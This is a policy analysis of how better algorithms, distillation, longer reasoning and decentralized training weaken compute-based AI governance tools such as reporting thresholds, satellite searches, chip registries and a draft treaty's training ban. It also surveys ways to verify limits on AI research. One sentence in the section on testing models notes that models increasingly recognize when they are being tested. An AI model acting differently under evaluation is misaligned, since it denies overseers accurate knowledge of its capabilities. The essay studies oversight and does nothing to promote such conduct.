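The EU's reporting threshold, the draft treaty's training ban and the search for hidden data centers all depend on dangerous models needing a lot of hardware to train. The amount needed falls as developers find better methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train will take 10^25 a year later. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times to about 60, so some tracking tools could stay useful for years and others could already be losing their value.

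### Measuring the yearly gain

The simplest method is to choose a test score, list each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measure how fast the compute falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does this for models from 2023 to 2025. As a check, the post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher, and took about a tenth of the training compute. Over a full year, that pace would cut the compute by a factor of about 40.

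Researchers can also fit a formula to many models at once:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the effect of compute on capability, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Researchers estimate k from families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same methods, then calculate b for every other model. The yearly gain in efficiency is

g = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

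An error in k matters a lot because k is in the exponent. If the true k is half the estimate, a gain of 6 times a year becomes 36 times or more.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this approach after placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale. According to the MIRI post, their main estimate of k comes from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

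### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. It covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, Anson Ho tries to account for all training. Ho also worked on the 2024 and 2025 papers, so those three estimates aren't fully independent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a figure based on the falling price of using open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

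| Source | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (best guess) | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times; 20 as an overall guess | 2 to 200 for the guess |

MIRI's figures are the highest partly because they measure catching up, or matching a capability another developer has already reached. The later developer knows the capability is possible, may have read about the methods, and can train on the first model's output. A secret project would have the same advantages, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one for tracking. The 2024 estimate is a better guide to how much pretraining methods have improved.

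The catch-up figures are also unstable. The rates for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to almost 30,000 times a year. Scher averaged them using weights he chose and got 57, which he rounds to 60. The median was 16. A commenter suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were inflating the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Newer models may also do better on tests than in real work, which would make progress look faster than it is.

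A tenfold gain a year seems a reasonable planning figure for catching up. But given the ranges in the table, a government should also check whether its plans would still work if the gain were threefold or sixtyfold.

### How long a run stays large enough to notice

Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP to train today, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes C0 ÷ g^t. To find when it drops to a smaller amount C1, set the two equal and solve for t:

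t = ln(C0 ÷ C1) ÷ ln(g)

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 16.7 times the 3 × 10^25 FLOP of the ninety-day run in the earlier examples. That smaller run needs a site of about 13 megawatts, slightly above the size that satellites can usually recognize. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3 each year, a run of that size could match Grok 4 after about 2.6 years (t = ln 16.7 ÷ ln 3 = 2.81 ÷ 1.10).

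The same calculation applies to the other tools. The table shows how many years it would take for the computing power needed to match Grok 4's capability to fall to each limit.

| Limit | FLOP | 3 times a year | 6 times | 16 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American state laws | 10^26 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Satellite search (10,000 H100s for 90 days) | 3 × 10^25 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
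| EU notice | 10^25 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| US cloud license rule (758 H100s for 90 days) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Draft treaty's ban on training | 10^24 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Clusters the draft treaty exempts (16 H100s for 90 days) | 5 × 10^22 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the computing power needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 16 each year, a developer could match Grok 4 in December 2026 with about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold.

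The amount of compute we start from matters as much as the rate at which the requirement falls. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Algorithms probably didn't improve fivefold in a month, so Grok 4 may have used more compute than it needed. If we start from 10^26 FLOP instead, and the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, it reaches the satellite limit in only 1.1 years.

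The formula also leaves out improvements in chips, whose computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. Multiplying g by 1.6 accounts for this, and shortens the wait from 2.6 years to 1.8 if g is 3, and from 1.6 years to 1.2 if g is 6. A developer could also shorten the wait by running 10,000 H100s for a year instead of ninety days. If g is 3, that would cut it from 2.6 years to 1.3 even without better chips.

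A secret project that lacks know-how would need more compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need for the same capability. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by 3 times a year, a secret project with methods that much worse than the best would be almost four years behind. It could catch up faster by hiring people from a leading company or stealing its code.

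### What developers with more chips gain

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that better algorithms also help whoever has the most hardware. If efficiency triples, a developer with 10,000 H100s can do what used to take 30,000, and one with 100,000 can do what used to take 300,000. The large developer may widen its lead if it is also buying chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10. At that rate, a leader's effective compute grows a hundredfold in two years. A hidden site that can't add or replace chips gets only the ninefold gain from algorithms over the same period.

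In a race, this means the leader will usually reach a dangerous capability first and have some time to prepare. It could use its own model to find and fix software flaws before a smaller developer's model can exploit them. That time is less useful against a threat such as a new pathogen, where defense may take much longer than attack. Under a treaty that bans large training runs, the leaders no longer move ahead while a developer that cheats catches up.

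Small developers may also benefit less from each improvement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various innovations to measure how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold. The main exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM, an older design, needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

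Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the level of compute typical in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. They estimate that efficiency at that scale had improved about 3,400-fold since 2012, mostly through the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the improvement may have been only 20-fold.

This is only partly reassuring for inspectors, because the hidden clusters they worry about are large by this standard. In ninety days, 320 H100s can do 10^24 FLOP, far more than the 2023 figure, so a secret project of that size would get most of the large-scale gains. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used at most about 10^18 FLOP. And Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent progress comes from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test and which a small developer can also buy or copy.

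The finding strengthens the case for limiting large runs. If researchers can recognize the most valuable improvements only in large experiments, a limit on compute will also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

Running many copies of a model takes a lot of hardware, even if training it didn't. If one copy needs eight H100s, a hidden site with 320 could run 40 copies, while a company with a million could run 125,000. Each copy can work on several tasks at once, but the hidden site still couldn't match the company's research output. That limits how far a secret project could get by having AI systems do its research, but it doesn't prevent harms that someone could cause with a few good answers from a single copy.

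### Distillation and longer reasoning

Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, partly because of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% as much training compute, according to Epoch AI. A regulator who looked only at DistilBERT's training compute would think it about 33 times less significant than BERT. The EU's rules on counting compute allow this mistake.

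Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it spreads existing capabilities more than it creates new ones. If a treaty lets people keep using today's models, a cheat could distill them. An AI company can watch for customers who collect millions of answers, but it can't watch someone who has downloaded an open model. To go beyond existing models, the cheat would still have to do a larger training run or find better methods.

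The other reason is that developers can add compute when a model is used, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. On some science and mathematics tests, letting early models reason at length before answering helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. On such tasks, a reasoning model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could match an older kind of model trained with 3 × 10^26, though only the older model would exceed the American states' threshold.

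The cost of longer reasoning may not deter anyone. The MIRI post cites a study in which AI models developed working software attacks for about $24 each. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that only large clusters may have enough capacity for tasks that need much more reasoning than that, and inspectors would already be watching those clusters under a treaty. But it also warns that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models, even on clusters of only a few chips.

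A promise to delete such a model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can yet prove that no copies remain. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore thinks preventing anyone from training a dangerous model is much easier than containing it afterwards.

### Lowering the thresholds

Governments can respond to better algorithms by lowering their limits at the same pace:

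limit after t years = starting limit ÷ g^t

A ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years if efficiency triples each year, and to 10^22 if it improves tenfold each year. The smallest cluster that could exceed the limit in ninety days would shrink from 320 H100s to 36 in the first case and about 3 in the second. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become unworkable at some point if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

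Searches for hidden sites would fail well before that. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses have a similar power demand. At that size, satellite images and electricity records would give investigators far too many places to visit, so they would have to rely on informants.

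A chip registry and location checks would stay useful longer because they track each chip wherever it goes. But as algorithms improve, inspectors could tolerate fewer missing chips. In a register of 40 million chips, they need about 12,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 false entries. For 320 false entries, they need about 375,000, which they could do only if signatures were checked automatically.

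Inspections inside declared data centers would hold up best, since a lower limit doesn't make a known chip harder to monitor. But inspectors would have to cover many more buildings, which adds to the cost. Secret chip factories could also eventually become feasible if cheats needed only simpler chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centers to become the main problem first.

Reporting laws are harder to adjust. Lowering the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP would keep older dangerous capabilities covered but would also bring in many harmless models. Hooker's rising thresholds would leave out the harmless models but would also stop covering those capabilities. A law could combine the two approaches, with a rising threshold for routine reports and a falling one for models with particular capabilities, such as skill in biology. The falling threshold would depend on tests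 for those capabilities.

### Testing models directly

Capability tests measure what a model can do, so an authority doesn't have to guess it from training compute. They could also show how fast compute limits need to fall. An authority could test new models every few months on a common scale like the one Ho and colleagues built, and compare each score with the reported compute. If models trained with 10^24 FLOP began to score as well as last year's models trained with 10^25, the authority would know that efficiency had improved tenfold.

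Testing a company's models might also expose secret research. If a treaty freezes both compute and algorithms, the models shouldn't keep getting better. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests treating an unexplained improvement as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating, because nobody can predict exactly how a training change will affect capability. Models are also increasingly able to recognize tests.

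A good score on a test shows that a model has a skill, but a model that scores poorly may still have it, and better prompts or a little extra training may bring it out later. Inspectors can test only the models they have access to, so tests are most useful for models from known developers and can't replace the search for hidden hardware.

### Could inspectors check a limit on research?

Lower limits and better tests are responses to progress in algorithms, but they don't slow it. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Scher examines 28 ways to support or verify such restrictions, but doesn't decide which research a treaty should ban.

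Monitoring hardware would detect only some of the banned work. Scher cites a study which found that developers had used fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A single server can provide that much computing power, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still want big clusters, where inspectors could look for banned work.

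| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers | Secret projects | Small projects have few witnesses |
| Resident auditors, automated code review | Banned work at known companies | The reviewing software can make mistakes or be tricked |
| Review of training code on monitored clusters | New methods in large runs | Does not cover hidden clusters |
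| Monitoring of what people ask AI models to do | AI systems doing banned research | Users can disguise their requests |

Whistleblower rewards have a precedent in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Reviewing training code seems especially valuable because it makes secret discoveries less useful. A cheat could develop a better algorithm on one hidden server but couldn't use it for a large run on monitored chips without showing inspectors the code.

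Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers matter most for frontier AI, which is a fairly small number to watch. He guesses, speculatively by his own account, that a legal ban would cut work on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce the yearly gain from 3 times to about 1.12 times, and the 2.6 years until Grok 4's capability reached the satellite limit would grow to 26. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

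These restrictions would be much more intrusive than counting chips. Inspectors would read code, question scientists and perhaps monitor their work computers, and a government could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. The restrictions would also need every major AI power to cooperate. A country that paused alone could restrict its own researchers, but its rivals would continue to improve their algorithms.

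The methods aimed at researchers will lose much of their value if AI systems learn to do the research themselves. A secret project would then need few or no human experts, so there would be fewer people who could be interviewed or who could report it. The project would still need chips to run the AI systems and test their ideas, which is why Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for a ban on research.

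## When training is spread over many sites

Better algorithms let developers train a model with fewer chips. Decentralized training usually takes more chips, but the chips don't have to be in the same building or even the same country. Decentralization weakens tools that look for large sites much more than tools that count chips.

Developers may spread a training run for very different reasons:

- A large company may link several of its own campuses because no single place can supply enough power.
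- One developer may use many small sites, either because it can't get a large one or because it wants to stay below a legal limit.
- Volunteers may each contribute some chips over the internet to train a model that none of them could train alone.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" when one company directs the work and "decentralised" only when volunteers do it without a central coordinator. The difference matters to regulators because they can order a company to report or stop a run, but a network of volunteers may have nobody to whom they can give that order.

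### Why distance slows training

In each step of training, groups of chips process different batches of data and calculate changes to the model's weights. They then average their changes so that every group starts the next step with the same weights. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips do this several times a second, which is practical over the fast cables inside a data center.

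Sharing updates during training is much harder over long distances. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each update takes 2 bytes per parameter. A site then has to send 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. If the calculations in a step take 10 seconds, the chips are busy for only 10 of every 170 seconds, or about 6% of the time.

The solution is to exchange updates less often:

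added time = time per exchange ÷ (steps between exchanges × time per step)

If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, they work for 5,000 seconds in between, and the 160 seconds add only about 3%.

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Google researchers published in 2023:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
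2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
4. The sites share these changes, average them and apply the average to the starting weights.
5. Every site takes the resulting model as its new starting point.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites, because each copy learns from different data and drifts away from the others. Going from one site to eight costs about as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then

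extra compute needed = 1.5^(log(number of sites) ÷ log 8)

By this formula, 20 sites need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single site to get the same result, and 10,000 sites need about 6 times as much. The second figure is a long extrapolation from experiments with only a few sites.

Longer gaps between exchanges aren't enough over a home internet connection. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the 200 gigabytes in the example would take more than seven hours to send. Developers therefore also compress the updates, for example by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. Making the update a hundred times smaller would cut the time to about four and a half minutes.

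These methods reduce traffic between sites, but the chips within each site still exchange data constantly. Each site also normally needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Some developers avoid this by splitting the model between sites, which must then exchange intermediate results. Splitting becomes more practical as models grow. If a developer doubles the width of a model's layers, the sites send twice as much data but do four times as much arithmetic, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

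Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because many machines can generate trial answers separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines or groups of machines. But it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally, which suggests that even a company committed to decentralized training sees advantages in keeping its chips together.

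### Companies that link their own campuses

Large companies already train across several data centers. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Google has since introduced a network for jobs too large for one data center, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for the same purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

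These companies may not need DiLoCo. DriveNets (2026), which sells network technology, claims to have connected two data centers 52 miles apart at 111 terabits per second. The 200-gigabyte update would cross that link in about 14 milliseconds, so the sites could exchange updates at every training step.

Spreading a run across large sites does little to hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would draw about 830 megawatts, more than eighty times the size at which satellites can usually recognize a site. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this. Analysts who estimate the largest possible run from a site's power will need to add up all the campuses a company has linked.

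### The largest runs over the internet

Runs over the ordinary internet are far smaller. The best documented is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe as the largest of its kind in both compute and model size. The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in ordinary data centers. The compute figures come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

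| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 | In a data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 82.9% |
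| Llama 2 70B | In a data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 84.3% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage. Covenant-72B did slightly better than the two data center models on MMLU and slightly worse on HellaSwag.

That is a big improvement on the earlier internet runs, but Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, almost three years before Covenant-72B. As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also doesn't show how much the training method reduced quality, because the models learned from different data. Better data may have made up for some of the loss from training over the internet.

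The participants in Covenant-72B trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so their chips were busy about 94% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. At least 70 participants contributed, though never more than 20 in the same round. Each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost over $250,000 even at the H100's lower price.

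Twenty participants with eight B200s each would have roughly 360 H100-equivalents. These chips would draw about half a megawatt in a single building, so satellites would probably have missed them there too. Spreading a run over many sites helps to hide it from satellites only if the chips would be easy to spot in one place, which usually means more than about 10,000 H100s.

0G Labs (2026) claims a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, from July 2025. The number of parameters doesn't show how long a model trained or how well it performs. In March 2026 the company said it was retraining the model in public and would release the weights and test results, which should make the claim easier to judge.

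### How far internet training can grow

Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

The most recent records suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about fifteen months earlier, which is a little over fivefold growth a year. At that rate, decentralized runs would hardly gain on the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the 20-fold rate started from very small projects, which can grow quickly with little money.

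Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable, even at frontier scale, and that gathering enough chips will be harder. It uses two earlier networks to estimate how many chips a decentralized project might attract.

The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A network of that speed could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as it took to train GPT-4. But this figure doesn't account for the compute lost by spreading a run over many sites. If a run over 10,000 sites needs six times as much compute as a run in one place, the result would only match a single-site run of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues also warn that protein simulation and AI training differ so much that their speeds aren't directly comparable.

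The second is Bitcoin, whose miners have equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site, which could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin miners invested because they expected to be paid, and it isn't clear that a shared AI model could earn enough to attract as much investment. By mid-2025, the leading startups in decentralized training had raised about $145 million, around 0.5% of the value of the miners' equipment.

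Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs probably won't reach the frontier this decade. That seems right, so such runs are unlikely to decide a race between the United States and China. Large companies can also adopt any training method the volunteers invent, and they have far more chips to use it on.

The treaty is more exposed to training spread over many sites because its limits are far below the compute used in frontier runs. Covenant-72B already used about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft treaty would ban training. A run would need about twenty times as much compute as Covenant-72B to reach the EU's reporting threshold, which would take one year if the compute used in such runs grew 20-fold a year and almost two if it grew fivefold.

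### Small sites and large totals

| Tool | Linked campuses | One developer with many small sites | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Find the campuses | May miss every site | Miss nearly every site |
| Rules on the size of a site | Apply | May not apply to any site | Rarely apply |
| Chip registry | Shows the company's total | Shows the total if it links related owners | Lists data center chips under many owners |
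| Cloud identity checks | Useful for rented sites | Work within one provider | Show many separate customers |
| Training-run reports | Cover the whole run | Cover the whole run if the developer is honest | Need someone to take responsibility |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if decentralized training keeps growing, and calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The warning is convincing for satellites and for rules that apply only to sites above a certain size. It doesn't apply in the same way to ownership records, because splitting a run that needs 10,000 H100s across twenty buildings doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs.

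A training run spread over many sites probably needs more chips than one at a single site. With the 1.8-fold loss for 20 sites, a developer would need about 18,000 H100s to match what 10,000 could do in one place in ninety days. That would leave more chips missing from a registry and more purchases for the developer to explain. The loss also makes a compute threshold slightly stricter, since a spread-out run that reaches 10^25 FLOP produces a weaker model than a run of the same size in one place.

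Under a treaty, inspectors would have to focus more on the total number of missing chips than on the largest site they might have overlooked. Koopmanschap and Barten take this approach, treating undetected chips as able to break an agreement if their combined computing power exceeds the limit.

Identity checks are weaker if a customer divides its work between providers, because each provider sees only part of it. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid triggering reports. They think that it will be hard to detect unless providers share information, and that work on customer checks is moving too slowly.

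Network traffic may not reveal such a run either. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, so the traffic between them was much less regular than in an ordinary run. A provider could still see the constant traffic inside its own data center, but couldn't tell from it whether the job was part of a larger run.

### Gaming cards

Most proposed registries cover only data center chips. Gaming graphics cards can also train AI models, though more slowly and with less memory. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis and leave open whether they could be used to break an agreement.

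In June 2026, the startup Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands of different graphics processors, including gaming cards, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). The article, by an advocate of the approach, argues that the major objections to decentralized training have been overcome one by one. The Pluralis run shows that gaming cards can contribute to training, but its model had only a ninth as many parameters as Covenant-72B.

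Suppose a gaming card does a sixth of the work of an H100. Matching 10,000 H100s would take 60,000 cards if spreading the run lost no efficiency, and 360,000 if it cut efficiency sixfold. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, too few for the sixfold case.

This makes gaming cards a small gap in a limit of 10^25 FLOP or more, but a larger one in the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. Registering every card would mean tracking millions of households, which would be expensive and intrusive. Governments could instead ask sellers to report very large orders, which would help them notice a company filling a building with gaming cards, but not volunteers who already own theirs.

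### Adding up chips under common control

The most direct remedy for compute structuring is to apply a limit to all the chips that one person or company controls, wherever they are. Suppose a company owns 400 H100s, its subsidiary owns 300, and it rents another 200 from a cloud provider. Each group is below the 758-H100 threshold in the US cloud rule, but under a rule on common control, the company would have to count all 900 together.

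An AI law could make it an offense to divide a training run in order to avoid a legal duty, as American law already does for splitting cash deposits. Banks have to add up a customer's cash deposits over a day and report totals above $10,000, and a customer who splits deposits to avoid the report commits a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Under a similar AI law, prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous.

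To add up the computing used across many sites, an authority would need to collect totals from all cloud providers, match them with the chip registry and work out which customers have the same owners. Shell companies would be as much of a problem as they are in ordinary identity checks. The authority would also learn a lot about honest companies. A university with 900 chips in a dozen unrelated projects could easily report its total, but it would have good reason to object if the rule also required inspectors in every laboratory.

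Volunteers aren't under common control, so this rule would miss them. The draft treaty's definition of a cluster could still cover their chips, since the chips work together on a job. For Covenant-72B, an authority could have asked Covenant AI, the company behind the project, to report the total. The run also relied on a validator, which chose the updates to accept in each round, and on the internet company Cloudflare, which stored them. Some developers want to build networks without a central point. None had fully succeeded by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, but if one does, there may be nobody to send a report or stop a run.

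Governments should be careful about banning projects that spread training over many sites outright. These projects can produce open models that no large company controls, and could let hospitals, for example, train a model together without sharing patient records. Requiring projects to report only above the compute threshold that applies to everyone else would exempt the small ones.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends combining a chip registry and location checks with whistleblower programs, short-notice inspections and cluster rules that count memory as well as computing speed. Memory matters because a site normally has to hold the whole model to train it. Whistleblowers could be more useful than in an ordinary run because many sites need more people to install and maintain the equipment. Rahman expects both the registry and whistleblower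 programs to work well against private developers, but expects the registry to be only moderately effective against a government and whistleblower programs to be weak there.
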